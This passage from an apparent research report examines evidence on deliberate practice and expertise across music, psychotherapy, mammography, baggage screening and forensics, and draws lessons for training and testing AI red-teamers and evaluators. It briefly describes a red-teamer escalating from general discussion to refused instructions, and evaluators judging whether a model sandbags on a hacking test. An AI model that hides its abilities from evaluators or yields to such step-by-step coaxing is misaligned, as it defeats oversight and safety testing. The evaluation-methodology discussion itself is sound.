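The 61 per cent figure is harder to defend because it depends heavily on the assumed reliabilities. Ericsson had previously put the reliability of remembered practice at 0.7 to 0.8. If both reliabilities were 0.8, the same correlation would give 46 per cent. The three music correlations averaged 0.71, and correcting that average under the original assumptions gives 0.71/√(0.6 × 0.8) = 1.02, although no correlation can exceed 1. With only three studies, chance may have pushed the average up, but the result is still a reason not to apply one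 pair of reliabilities to every field.

Practice with a teacher's guidance correlated with performance at 0.56, and practice without it at 0.51, a difference that was not significant. This counts against the idea that a teacher makes practice more effective, and might be somewhat encouraging for a field with few qualified teachers, such as AI red-teaming. But the comparison is of only eight correlations with six, and the people who practised without regular guidance may still have learned their methods from coaches or books.

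### How an unreliable measure hides the effect of practice

Random errors in measuring practice or performance weaken the correlation between them, an effect that psychologists call attenuation. Ericsson and Harwell's correction reverses it, using the same formula that relates the observed correlation between two skill tests to the true one. Suppose the true correlation between practice and skill is 0.5, the practice measure has a reliability of 0.8, and the performance measure has a reliability of only 0.4. The observed correlation will then be

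0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.28

Practice would appear to explain 8 per cent of the variance when it really explains 25 per cent. A researcher would also need about 96 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.28 at the usual level of significance, compared with about 29 for a correlation of 0.5. A company that compared the training records and contest scores of its 30 red-teamers could therefore easily find no significant relationship, even if practice mattered a great deal.

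Reliability varies greatly even among sports with exact timing. Ericsson and Harwell cite estimates of 0.9 for the consistency of cross-country skiers' results over a year and 0.15 for triathletes'. If the true correlation between practice and performance were 0.5 in both sports and the practice measure had a reliability of 0.8, researchers would observe correlations of about 0.42 among the skiers and 0.17 among the triathletes. They might conclude that practice matters much more in skiing, even though the sports differed only in how consistently results reflected skill.

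The near-zero result for professions could therefore reflect a weak effect of practice, weak measures, or both. Random measurement error is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If remembered practice has a reliability of 0.6, the performance measure would need a reliability below 0.02, making it almost pure noise, to reduce a true correlation of 0.5 to 0.05. But if the observed average was low partly by chance, and the studies' true average was closer to 0.25, a performance reliability of about 0.4 would be enough.

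A measure can also be consistent without measuring the skill. An insurance seller with a wealthy district may outsell a better colleague every year, so the sales figures would be reliable but a poor guide to ability. The attenuation formula corrects only for random error, not for low construct validity. Measures of practice can have the same problem. A referee might record fitness training perfectly, but those hours would not predict whether the referee recognises a foul.

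Narrow samples weaken correlations too. Hambrick and colleagues report a later analysis of sports in which practice explained only 1 per cent of the variance in performance among elite athletes. Ericsson and Harwell attribute such results to restriction of range, meaning that the people in the sample are too similar for differences to show. If practice and performance correlate at 0.5 among all athletes, and both follow bell curves, the correlation among the best tenth of performers will be only about 0.23. Hambrick and colleagues accept that restriction of range affects the result, but point out that the 1993 paper had claimed a close relationship even among elite performers. A study of red-teamers at a company that hires only contest winners would face the same problem.

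A low correlation between practice and performance in a new profession is weak evidence that its members cannot improve through practice. However, a better measure of performance would not necessarily reveal a strong effect. Researchers have to establish the measure's reliability separately, for example by testing the same people twice, before they can tell whether the correlation is low because the measure is unreliable or because practice has little effect.

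### Why remembered hours cannot establish cause

Errors of memory can make a correlation larger as well as smaller. The attenuation formula assumes that the errors are random, but successful people may remember working harder than they did, especially if they believe that hard work made them successful. Unsuccessful people may remember working less than they did. Either tendency would make practice look more important than it was. Ericsson and colleagues point out that talented people could also understate their practice to seem more gifted, which would lower the correlation.

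Even with perfect records, a more basic problem would remain, because people choose how much to practise. A child who learns the violin quickly may enjoy it more, receive more praise and attract a better teacher, and therefore practise more. If, for illustration, aptitude correlated at 0.7 with both hours of practice and performance, and practice itself had no effect, practice and performance would still correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, almost as strongly as in the studies of games. Ericsson and colleagues acknowledged that they had not designed their studies to test whether the most talented people practise more.

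The tendency to practise may be partly inherited. Hambrick and colleagues cite a large twin study in which genetic differences accounted for about half of the variance in hours of music practice. A correlation between hours and skill therefore mixes the effect of practice with the effects of whatever led people to practise. Practice could still be useful, because a gene could improve someone's playing by making them more willing to practise.

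Selection can also hide a real benefit of practice. If weaker students study more because they are struggling, those who study most may still get the lowest marks, even if studying helps all of them. Managers may likewise send their least able employees on the most training courses. A red-teaming company that did this might find that its most-trained testers had the worst records and wrongly conclude that the courses did harm.

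Total practice hours also leave out how people used them. Ericsson and Harwell describe older professional pianists who had practiced an average of 57,739 hours, compared with 17,927 for young experts, but did not play better. Much of the older pianists' practice after training had gone into maintaining their skill. Practice over the previous ten years predicted their performance better than the lifetime total. For red-teamers, whose targets change with every new model, a lifetime total may be an even poorer guide.

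The 2014 meta-analysis excluded experiments in which researchers gave training to some people and not to others. Its percentages therefore measure how strongly differences in practice correlate with differences in performance, and do not predict how much a given person would gain from another hundred hours. To estimate that gain, researchers need to randomly assign people to different kinds or amounts of practice and test them on the same tasks. Random assignment makes it unlikely that aptitude explains the result, but they still need a measure reliable enough to detect the improvement.

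## Long-term records and training trials in professions with weak feedback

Like evaluators, some other professionals seldom learn whether they were right. A psychotherapist, for example, may never hear how a former patient is doing a year later. Researchers have followed therapists for years to see whether they improve with experience, and have recently begun trials in which some therapists receive deliberate practice and others don't. Most of this work doesn't depend on people's memories of how much they practised, which is a weakness of the research on violinists and chess players.

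### When experience teaches people something

Psychologists have long disagreed about how good experts are. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, attributed the disagreement to which experts researchers had studied. Decision researchers had looked mainly at people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while researchers who studied thinking had concentrated on people whose subject matter does not change, such as physicists.

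Shanteau's review found expertise among livestock judges, soil judges, astronomers, test pilots and chess masters, and poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts. Experts tended to do well when outcomes were predictable, they had plenty of experience and good feedback, and the thing they judged did not change. A psychiatrist's patient, unlike a soil judge's sample, may change from one week to the next.

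Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), reached a similar answer from opposite starting points. Klein had studied fire commanders, who often made good decisions by recognising a familiar pattern. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt certain about each new candidate.

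They agreed that people can trust a professional's intuition under two conditions. The environment must be regular, with stable relationships between what the professional can observe and what happens next. The professional must also have had adequate opportunity to learn those relationships through long practice with rapid, unambiguous feedback.

Some nurses in intensive care units for newborn babies meet both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. They could not explain how, but researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. The signs were real, and the nurses had seen many sick babies and soon learned from the blood test whether they were right.

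People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments where this happens "wicked". Kahneman and Klein repeat his example of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so many of them caught typhoid from him. This seemed to confirm his intuition.

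In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, Brooker (2019) recommends that fellow engineers read the abstract of a later paper by Hogarth and his co-authors. The paper distinguishes the setting where people learn from the setting where they use what they have learned, and calls an environment kind if the two match closely. By this standard, an auditing game with prompt and accurate marking can still be wicked if its planted flaws differ from natural ones.

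### Breaking a model and clearing a model

Suppose a red-teamer is trying to talk a particular model into giving instructions that it should refuse. The model's behaviour is fairly regular, so the red-teamer might notice that it is more likely to give details if it has agreed to discuss the subject in general terms. The same message may work once and fail the next time, but this does not rule out skill. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a regular environment because good bets win more often in the long run. The red-teamer also gets a reply within seconds and can try again dozens of times in an afternoon, so the task comes close to meeting both conditions.

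What a tester has learned may stop working if a new version of the model behaves differently. A tester who knows little chemistry may also accept a fluent but useless recipe as a success. That tester will feel increasingly skilled while getting better at making the model produce convincing but useless answers.

An evaluator may have to decide whether a model that scores low on a hacking test lacks the ability or is hiding it. It isn't clear that the first condition holds here, because the detecting team in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game found no dependable sign by trying different prompts, though training the models worked better. The second condition clearly fails, because nobody tells the evaluator the answer for a real model.

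The little feedback evaluators get may be misleading. If one model in 50 were sandbagging, an evaluator who cleared every model would be right 98 per cent of the time without any skill. False alarms can also appear to be confirmed, much as in the typhoid cases. If an evaluator flags a model that isn't sandbagging and the company trains it further, its score may rise because the training taught it something. The evaluator will probably conclude that the model had the ability all along.

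Many people do both jobs, which makes overconfidence more likely. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for cases where professionals are skilled at some of their tasks but not others, which they believe is the norm. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. An auditor may be good at checking how much customers owe a company but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. The second task is the closer parallel to looking for a model that hides its abilities. A red-teamer who breaks models every day constantly sees evidence of their own skill, and may carry that confidence over to judging that a model is safe.

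Kahneman and Klein's conditions concern intuition, so an evaluator whose situation doesn't meet them can still do good work by running a controlled experiment. Researchers who conclude that an environment is irregular because its experts perform badly would also be reasoning in a circle if they then used the irregularity to explain the bad performance. Kahneman and Klein come close to this when they discuss political forecasters. For AI evaluation, it would be better to find out directly which signs distinguish flawed models from clean ones.

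When the signs are weak, professionals may do better if they combine them using a fixed rule. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared professionals' judgements with those of formulas. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and the professionals in eight, with no difference in the other 65. Much of the formulas' advantage came from consistency, since people often judge the same case differently on different days. But building a formula requires a reliable criterion, many similar cases and stable conditions, and AI evaluation has little of any of these so far.

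### Which therapists count as experts

Shanteau classed both clinical psychologists and psychiatrists as poor performers. In *Improving Expertise in Psychotherapy*, Tracey, Wampold and colleagues (2015) defend their 2014 argument that there was no evidence of expertise in the profession, by which they meant that therapists do not improve with time in practice. They allow that some therapists may be experts, but point out that people disagree about how to identify them.

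One way to identify expert therapists is by reputation, degrees or professional honours, but therapists regarded as experts have not made more accurate decisions than other therapists. Another way is to have specialists rate therapists' competence from recorded sessions. In general, these ratings have not predicted how patients fare, except to some extent in the treatment of depression. A third way is to test clinical judgement. In one study, master's students diagnosed depression better than experienced therapists did, and nobody has shown that therapists with more accurate judgement get better results.

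That leaves patients' outcomes, which Tracey and colleagues consider an essential part of any definition. But outcomes depend heavily on how ill and how motivated the patients are and how much support they have at home, and experienced therapists often get the more difficult patients. A fair comparison would need figures on normal results for each kind of patient, which most clinicians don't have.

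Shanteau and Weiss, two of the critics to whom Tracey and colleagues reply, distinguish coherence, which is agreement with a profession's accepted theory and practice, from correspondence, which is agreement with some external fact. Therapists probably become more coherent with experience, and the two critics think coherence may be a suitable standard for the profession. Tracey and colleagues reject that standard. The critics themselves give a good reason to reject it when they note that an astrologer can follow the rules of astrology perfectly without making accurate predictions.

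Anyone who certifies AI evaluators faces the same choice. Checking whether an evaluator followed the documented method, or asking senior evaluators whether they approve of a report, tests for coherence. Testing for correspondence requires comparing the evaluator's findings with a known answer or with what later happened.

### Comparing veterans with beginners

The quickest way to study how experience affects performance is to test people with different amounts of experience on the same day. Ericsson reports that general physicians with more years in practice were less accurate and less consistent at diagnosing heart sounds and X-rays than those who had finished training more recently. He mentions a similar pattern among auditors.

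Results like these do not show that any individual doctor got worse, because doctors who trained 30 years ago may have learned less about reading X-rays in medical school than recent graduates did. If each year's graduates were 0.2 percentage points more accurate than the previous year's, and nobody's accuracy changed after graduation, doctors with 30 years of experience would score six points below new doctors. Researchers call this a cohort effect.

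Other differences could bias the result in either direction. If the worst doctors leave the profession early, the veterans who remain will look better than the beginners even if nobody improves. The Society of Clinical Psychology's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?* points out that therapists with different amounts of experience may differ in many other ways, and that the most direct test of improvement is to measure the same people repeatedly.

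Cohort effects may be particularly large among red-teamers. Someone who joined the field in 2023 learned the work on models that were easy to break, while a newcomer may have practised only on recent ones. If the newcomer does better on a current model, a single test can't show whether the veteran's skills are out of date, the veteran never improved with experience, or the company now hires more able people.

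### The same therapists over several years

In 2016 Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues published *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?*, which they believed was the first large study to measure the same therapists' results over a long period. It used 18 years of records from an American university's counselling centre, covering 170 therapists and 6,591 patients. Therapists contributed a mean of 4.7 years of data and 39 patients each, with medians of 2.6 years and 19 patients.

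Patients answered a 45-item questionnaire about their symptoms, relationships and daily functioning before every session. Goldberg and colleagues measured improvement as the drop from each patient's first score to their last, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The average patient improved by 0.94 standard deviations, about the same as in clinical trials. The centre assigned patients mainly according to which therapists had free appointments, so experienced therapists were less likely to receive systematically harder cases.

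The researchers then fitted a model that, in simplified form, says

patient's improvement = starting level + (average yearly change + therapist's own deviation) × years + chance

The count of years starts with the therapist's first patient in the records. If therapists learn from experience, the average yearly change should be positive. It was −0.012 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.021 to −0.004). Goldberg and colleagues equate this to one fewer success per 148 patients for each additional year. The yearly decline is about a fifth of a point on the questionnaire, on which the average patient improved by 17 points.

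The decline is too small to matter to a patient, but the interval excludes even a slight average improvement. The result held after the researchers adjusted for the severity of patients' problems, the length of treatment, therapists' age and earlier training, and the size of their caseload, but they did not adjust for the calendar year in any of these checks. If students' problems became harder to treat over the 18 years in ways that the first questionnaire did not capture, therapists' results would have declined even if their skill hadn't.

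Germer, Weyrich and colleagues (2022), in *Does practice really make perfect?*, repeated the study of Goldberg and colleagues and found largely no association between therapists' experience and outcomes. The decline that Goldberg and colleagues found may therefore not be general, but neither study found that the typical therapist improves. These data give an employer no reason to expect better results from a therapist with fifteen years' experience than from one with five. Somebody hiring red-teamers has at least as much reason to be careful about relying on experience, since nobody has a comparable record for them.

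Some therapists may have improved. Goldberg and colleagues fitted a separate line to each therapist's results, and 67 of the 170 lines, or 39 per cent, sloped upwards. But most of these lines are based on very little data. For a therapist with 19 patients spread evenly over 2.6 years, the estimated yearly change has a standard error of about 0.34, nearly 30 times the average decline.

The full model gives a better estimate because it separates real differences between therapists from chance. If therapists' true yearly changes follow a bell curve with the spread the model estimated, just under a quarter of therapists were improving. Even a therapist at the 95th percentile would gain only about 0.015 a year. There was no sign of a sizeable group of therapists who learned quickly from ordinary practice.

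Therapists did get slightly better at one thing, which was keeping patients beyond the first two sessions. The odds that a patient would leave that early fell by about 2 per cent with each year of a therapist's experience. (*Correction to Goldberg et al. (2016)* (2023) fixed a sentence that had described the coding of these early departures backwards.) Kahneman and Klein's conditions would predict this kind of result, because a departure is obvious and the therapist learns about it within days. But the effect was tiny, and it was not quite significant when the researchers measured experience by number of patients.

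### Why the questionnaire scores did not help

The therapists at the counselling centre could look at their patients' scores at any time, and the results still did not improve. Tracey and colleagues had already concluded that information about outcomes is necessary for expertise but not sufficient. They note that giving therapists this information is associated with better results for patients, but that no one has shown it makes a given therapist better over time. A therapist who sees a patient getting worse can change the treatment but may not learn anything that helps the next patient.

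One likely reason is that a patient's score contains very little information about the therapist. In the counselling centre's records, differences between therapists accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in how much patients improved. If that share is written as ICC, the reliability of a therapist's average over n patients is

reliability = n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

With 39 patients, the reliability is about 0.28. To reach 0.8, a therapist would need about 400 patients, more than anyone in the study had. If a therapist tried a new technique on ten patients and compared their scores with the previous ten patients' scores, any difference would be almost entirely due to chance.

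The scores may also have been too encouraging. The study included only patients whose first score showed serious distress, and people often seek help when they feel worst. Some would have improved with any treatment or none. Therapists therefore probably saw improvement after most of what they did, including things that made no difference. Goldberg and colleagues cite research in which therapists overestimated their own effectiveness and failed to recognise patients who were getting worse. In a survey of over 4,000 therapists, most felt they had developed professionally over their careers.

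Tracey and colleagues recommend that therapists compare a patient's progress with the previous session, with their other patients, and with other therapists' patients. They also recommend that therapists state a hypothesis about a case and look for evidence against it, because people who look only for support usually find some. An evaluator could do the same by writing down, before a test, what result would show that a suspicion was wrong.

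Goldberg and colleagues suggest another explanation, that they measured the amount of experience and not its quality. Licensed therapists at the centre needed only 24 hours of further education every two years, and few therapists in ordinary practice rehearse difficult moments with immediate feedback. The records therefore show what happens when people mostly just do the job, rather than what well-designed training would achieve.

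### Training trials with simulated and real patients

Trials of deliberate practice for therapists usually train one small skill at a time. A trainee hears a short statement from a pretend client, such as "I'm starting to doubt it's a good fit", responds, gets feedback and responds again. The exercise ends after each response, which leaves time for many repetitions.

*The influence of deliberate practice on skill performance in therapeutic practice* (2024), a systematic review, found eleven studies, including seven separate randomised trials. In all seven trials, the group that received deliberate practice performed the skills better than the comparison group. The reviewers judged one trial to be at high risk of bias and had some concerns about the others. Still, seven trials are unlikely to agree by luck alone, so therapists can probably improve particular skills this way.

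*A systematic review of deliberate practice in psychotherapy* (2025) is much less encouraging, partly because it assessed whether deliberate practice improves therapy outcomes. It covered 20 studies published by June 2023, only three of which used deliberate practice as experts in the field now define it. The reviewers concluded that the evidence was too preliminary to support or refute its use.

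Individual studies show the difference between the two kinds of result most clearly. *Does Practice Make Perfect?* (Lagerberg, Boswell and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial and summarises four other studies, and the table shows all five. The alliance is the quality of the working relationship between patient and therapist. Changes are in standard deviations, and a dash means there is no result of that kind to compare.

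| Study | Compared with | Practised skills | Real patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop on responding to resistant clients | Traditional workshop | Better with simulated patients, also three months later | – |
| Workshop on interpersonal skills | Traditional workshop | Better with simulated patients | – |
| Workshop and coaching for seven doctoral students | Their own earlier ratings | Students rated themselves higher | No significant change in the alliance |
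| Eight-week course for Swedish therapists | Waiting list | – | Alliance −0.40 after the course, +0.49 on the waiting list |
| Seven-year programme at a Canadian agency | Nothing | – | Outcomes improved by 0.035 a year |

The two workshop trials have the best comparison groups, because therapists in both groups received training on the same subject. A comparison with a waiting list can't separate the effect of deliberate practice from the effect of taking a course. But therapists who have rehearsed short responses to pretend clients have an advantage on a test with simulated patients, because the test resembles their practice. Some of their gain may not carry over to an hour-long session with a real client.

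Outcomes at the Canadian agency improved by a total of about a quarter of a standard deviation over seven years, across 135 therapists and more than 5,000 patients, whereas Goldberg and colleagues found a slight decline at the counselling centre. The agency introduced deliberate practice together with routine monitoring of outcomes and had no control group, so either part of the programme could have produced the improvement, as could a change in the agency's staff or patients.

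Lagerberg and colleagues ran the only randomised trial in the table that collected ratings from real patients. They assigned 18 Swedish therapists to a weekly online course and 19 to a waiting list. Each session lasted 75 minutes, including 55 minutes of role-play in groups of two or three. Patients rated the alliance anonymously before and after the course. The researchers expected the trained therapists' ratings to rise, but those ratings fell, while the waiting-list therapists' ratings rose. The difference between the groups was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054).

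The ratings don't establish that the course made therapists worse. Patients gave 120 ratings before the course and only 64 afterwards, fewer than two per therapist. Because the ratings were anonymous, the researchers couldn't tell whether the same patients had answered both times. If the 64 ratings were divided equally, an effect would have had to be very large, about 0.7 standard deviations, for a simple comparison to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Therapists trying out new responses may also seem awkward to their patients for a while.

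The course was also quite different from what Ericsson meant by deliberate practice. Therapists got most of their feedback from one another, although the manual calls for a trained supervisor, and everyone followed the same programme of seven skills. A student ran the sessions in consultation with a certified coach. These choices kept the course affordable, and a new field with few qualified teachers would probably make the same ones. The trial is therefore a reason for caution about cheap group courses, but it is a poor test of individual coaching.

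In a study of 17 therapists and 1,632 patients, patients did better when their therapists reported spending more time on deliberate practice, but practice explained only 0.3 per cent of the variance in outcomes. The therapists reported their hours from memory, and another team could not replicate the finding.

### From a rehearsed skill to a better outcome

A course can succeed at teaching a skill without having a visible effect on patients, because the skill is only one influence on the outcome. Lagerberg and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.28 between the alliance and the outcome of therapy. Suppose a course improved the alliance by a full standard deviation, and suppose the whole of that correlation arose because a better alliance helps patients. Then

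expected gain in outcome = 1 × 0.28 = 0.28 standard deviations

The real gain would probably be smaller, because patients who are already recovering tend to get on better with their therapists. There is evidence that the alliance and the symptoms influence each other.

Researchers therefore need much larger trials to detect a gain in outcomes than a gain in skill. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of one standard deviation in a skill, they need about 17 people in each group. For the same chance of detecting a gain of 0.28 standard deviations in the outcome, they need about 200 patients in each group, and somewhat more because patients of the same therapist tend to have similar results. A small trial can easily find a clear improvement in skill but no significant change in outcomes, even if the skill helps patients.

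The same pattern would appear if the skill didn't help at all. Tracey and colleagues report that how closely therapists follow a treatment manual appears unrelated to how patients fare, and that following it too strictly may even make results worse. A course that taught therapists to follow the manual could therefore produce excellent scores without helping patients. Only a trial that measures both the skill and the outcome, with enough patients, can show whether the skill helps.

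A larger trial may do this. *Effects of deliberate practice and structured feedback in psychotherapy training (DeeP)* describes a plan to assign 240 trainees to deliberate practice, structured feedback, both, or ordinary teaching. The researchers will test the trainees' interpersonal skills and then examine the outcomes of their later therapies with real patients. If each trainee treated ten patients, each group would have 600, enough for a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations between two groups.

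A trial of training for red-teamers would face the same difficulty. After a course on attacks that build up over several messages, trainees would very likely do better at such attacks on the models they had practised on. An organiser could show this with a few dozen people in an afternoon. But the trainees might not find more of the serious flaws in a new product, because carrying out an attack is only one of the skills involved. To find out whether they did, the organiser would need many more testers and products, and would have to start recording the results of real work before the course began.

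## Validation studies of skill tests in other professions

Radiologists, airport screeners, forensic examiners and forecasters often learn late, or never, whether they were right. All four professions still have tests of skill, and researchers have compared scores on some of those tests with performance at work. The organisers of AI red-teaming contests and auditing games have not yet made this comparison.

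### Mammograms with known answers

Radiologists who read screening mammograms get little personal feedback, because clinical audits report mainly to the screening service. Cancers are also rare. The Australian readers in *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* (Qenam, Li and colleagues, 2024) found roughly 60 in every 10,000 mammograms. At that rate, a reader needs about 3,300 mammograms, most of a year's work, to find 20 cancers.

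*Personal and Network Dynamics in Performance of Knowledge Workers* describes a test set from the Australian BREAST programme, in which readers assess 60 cases from real screening in a single sitting. Biopsies confirmed 20 as cancers, and a clear screen two years later confirmed the other 40 as normal. Readers mark where they see a lesion and rate their confidence on a five-point scale. A modern system gives them case-by-case results as soon as they finish.

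The results include sensitivity (here, the share of cancers that the reader flags), specificity (the share of normal cases that the reader clears) and the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Like d′ for auditors, the AUC measures how well the reader tells cases apart, separately from how readily the reader raises an alarm.

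Readers in the English screening programme take a similar test, PERFORMS, every year. *The relationship between breast screening readers' real-life performance and their associated performance* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2018) mentions a regional study that found a strong correlation between PERFORMS results and cancer detection at work. National data suggest a weaker relationship. *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) used three years of real results for 447 readers and sorted them into four groups by whether their detection rates and recall rates (the share of women called back for more tests) were high or low. Readers with high detection rates had significantly higher AUCs on the test than readers who did badly on both measures. But judging by the published test statistic, the four groups account for only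 about 4 per cent of the variance in AUC, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.2. The test therefore has some criterion validity, but not enough to predict how a particular reader will do.

Qenam and colleagues asked whether test scores predict improvement. They correlated 41 readers' BREAST test results with the change in their detection rates from the two years before their first test to the two years after it.

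| Test result or characteristic | Correlation with change in detection rate |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.69 |
| Specificity | −0.53 |
| Share of lesions correctly located | 0.47 |
| Years of reading mammograms | 0.37 |
| AUC | 0.07 (not significant) |

Detection rates later rose among the readers who had flagged more cases in the test, rightly or wrongly. Their overall ability to tell cancers from normal cases made no detectable difference. This may be because they became more willing to recall women, since anyone who recalls more women will find more cancers. The study did not count any additional false alarms this might have caused. Qenam and colleagues reply that these readers also located lesions better, which is harder to achieve just by flagging more cases.

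Chance is another problem. A typical reader would find about 45 cancers in two years, so luck alone would make the change between the two periods vary by about 12 per 10,000 from reader to reader. The median rate of the 28 readers who improved rose by only about 10 per 10,000. They also started with a lower median than the 13 who declined (53 against 62), as one would expect if many had an unlucky first period. A correlation of 0.69 with such a noisy outcome is surprisingly high, and other researchers should repeat the study before anyone relies on it.

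Error rates in a test set also differ from error rates at work, so a hard test can rank readers well but give a misleading idea of how often they make mistakes. *Radiographers supporting radiologists in the interpretation of screening mammography* notes that readers tend to recall more cases in tests than in real screening. Its own test set contained deliberately difficult films. American radiologists who had read those films in ordinary practice had raised false alarms on 37 of the 95 without cancer.

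### Artificial threats in real luggage

Airport screeners look for bombs and guns that are very rarely there, and people tend to miss targets that seldom appear, a problem called the low-prevalence effect. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that occasionally merges a stored X-ray image of a weapon or explosive into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener has to decide whether to stop the bag, as with any other. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a screener who catches the threat learns immediately that it was artificial. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

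Threat image projection measures screeners during their normal work and makes targets less rare. However, merging a threat image with an X-ray of a bag can leave visible artefacts or put a weapon somewhere implausible. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) therefore asked screeners to rate the realism of a representative sample of the images in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* A screener who learns to spot artefacts will score well without getting better at finding real bombs. Auditors of AI models could learn to recognise the traces of planted faults in the same way.

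Detection improves with training. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies in which screeners needed initial and periodic computer-based training to reach and keep a high level of detection. Their learning is partly specific to the objects they have seen. *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* explains that screeners recognise a threat by matching it to images stored in memory, so detection depends on how closely a new object resembles a familiar one.

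In an experiment that Jason McCarley and colleagues published in 2004, people searched X-ray images of cluttered bags for knives over five sessions and got steadily better. Their eye movements showed that they had become better at recognising knives but no better at scanning the bag. Their performance dropped when the researchers introduced unfamiliar knives.

Teaching people what harmless objects look like may be a way round this. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* reports experiments in which novices learned to recognise 14 categories of permitted items, then searched simulated bags for threats. They could search effectively by setting aside what they recognised as safe. This is encouraging for jobs where nobody can list all the threats in advance, though the participants were not working screeners.

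Nobody can validate threat image projection against the detection of real bombs, the outcome that matters most, because real bombs are so rare that even the best screener in a country may never encounter one. The case for the test therefore depends on how closely its artificial threats resemble real ones. Much the same problem applies to testing AI evaluators who look for catastrophic flaws.

### Forensic tests, open and hidden

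A firearms examiner compares marks on bullets or cartridge cases and decides whether the same gun fired them. In court nobody knows the answer for certain, so researchers run controlled studies with ammunition from known guns. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* lists the usual aims of these studies as measuring accuracy, repeatability (whether one examiner gives the same answer twice) and reproducibility (whether different examiners give the same answer).

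The reported error rates are mostly low:

- For 173 firearms examiners who made 8,640 comparisons, *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* estimates that they wrongly matched 0.7 per cent of bullets and 0.9 per cent of cartridge cases from different guns. They wrongly excluded 2.9 and 1.9 per cent of those from the same gun.
- For 226 examiners of palm prints, the *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* gives 0.7 per cent false matches and 9.5 per cent false exclusions.
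- For 86 handwriting examiners, the published rate of false matches was 3.1 per cent.

About 80 per cent of the firearms examiners made no false matches or false exclusions on the bullets, and a few examiners made most of the errors. A test like this is good at finding those few, but it can't rank the rest because their scores are all at or near the maximum, as are those of the best players in the AI contests. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, add that independent analysts have raised serious concerns about the data behind the low firearms error rates.

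Laboratories also buy the proficiency tests that accreditation requires. Most of these tests are open, meaning that examiners know they are being tested. Error rates on the firearms tests from the main American provider, Collaborative Testing Services, are usually 1 per cent or less. The tests are designed to be easy, and the company's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier. Examiners still cite their perfect scores in court.

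The company's 2023 bullet test produced very different results. Examiners received bullets from a known gun and four questioned bullets, none of which came from that gun. One questioned bullet was of an obviously different type, and 98 per cent of examiners excluded it. On the other three, examiners made 161 false matches in 840 answers, or 19 per cent. They correctly excluded the bullet in 272 answers and called the comparison inconclusive in 407.

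What counts as the error rate depends on what one does with "inconclusive":

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Error rate on the three harder bullets |
|---|---|
| Count them as acceptable, as the company did | 19% |
| Leave them out | 37% |
| Count them as errors, because a correct answer existed | 68% |

The company accepted "inconclusive" because testers in three laboratories had given both that answer and exclusion before it sent the test out. This is consensus scoring, which judges answers against those of other practitioners. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, makes a similar complaint about the handwriting study, where leaving out inconclusive answers raises the rate of false matches from 3.1 to 3.6 per cent. The effect was small because few answers were inconclusive. Scurich and Albright would have examiners rate their confidence in every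 comparison, so that scorers could measure how well each person tells matches from non-matches without deciding how to score "inconclusive" answers. Anyone who tests AI evaluators will also have to decide how to handle inconclusive answers.

The professional association of firearms examiners blamed the examiners' decisions, but Scurich and Albright think the test was partly at fault. Some participants had assumed that at least one bullet had to match, which shows how strongly expectations can affect answers. The test kits also differed. One laboratory bought two and found clear marks on the bullets in one kit but marks too poor for a conclusion in the other. Some of the apparent difference between examiners may therefore have come from the kits.

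One examiner made a false match, and a colleague who already knew that conclusion agreed with it. Scurich and Albright cite a European study of real casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. The study could not show who was right, but it suggests that a second opinion is much weaker evidence than it appears when the second examiner knows the first one's conclusion.

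### What happens when examiners do not know

When staff know they are being tested, the remedy is to disguise the test as ordinary work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center has added mock cases to its own caseload since 2015. Staff in a separate quality division invent a suspect, an address and an offence, and prepare evidence such as a blood sample with a known alcohol level or a crowbar that a volunteer has handled. With help from the police, they submit it through the normal property room under a real officer's name. The laboratory aims for mock cases to make up about 5 per cent of the work.

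By the end of 2018 analysts had completed 901 mock cases and identified 51 of them as mock. They recognised some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer, and one examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection. Another correctly suspected a case because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never handled it. The laboratory gives a coffee-shop gift card to anyone who identifies a mock case and charges a dollar for a wrong guess.

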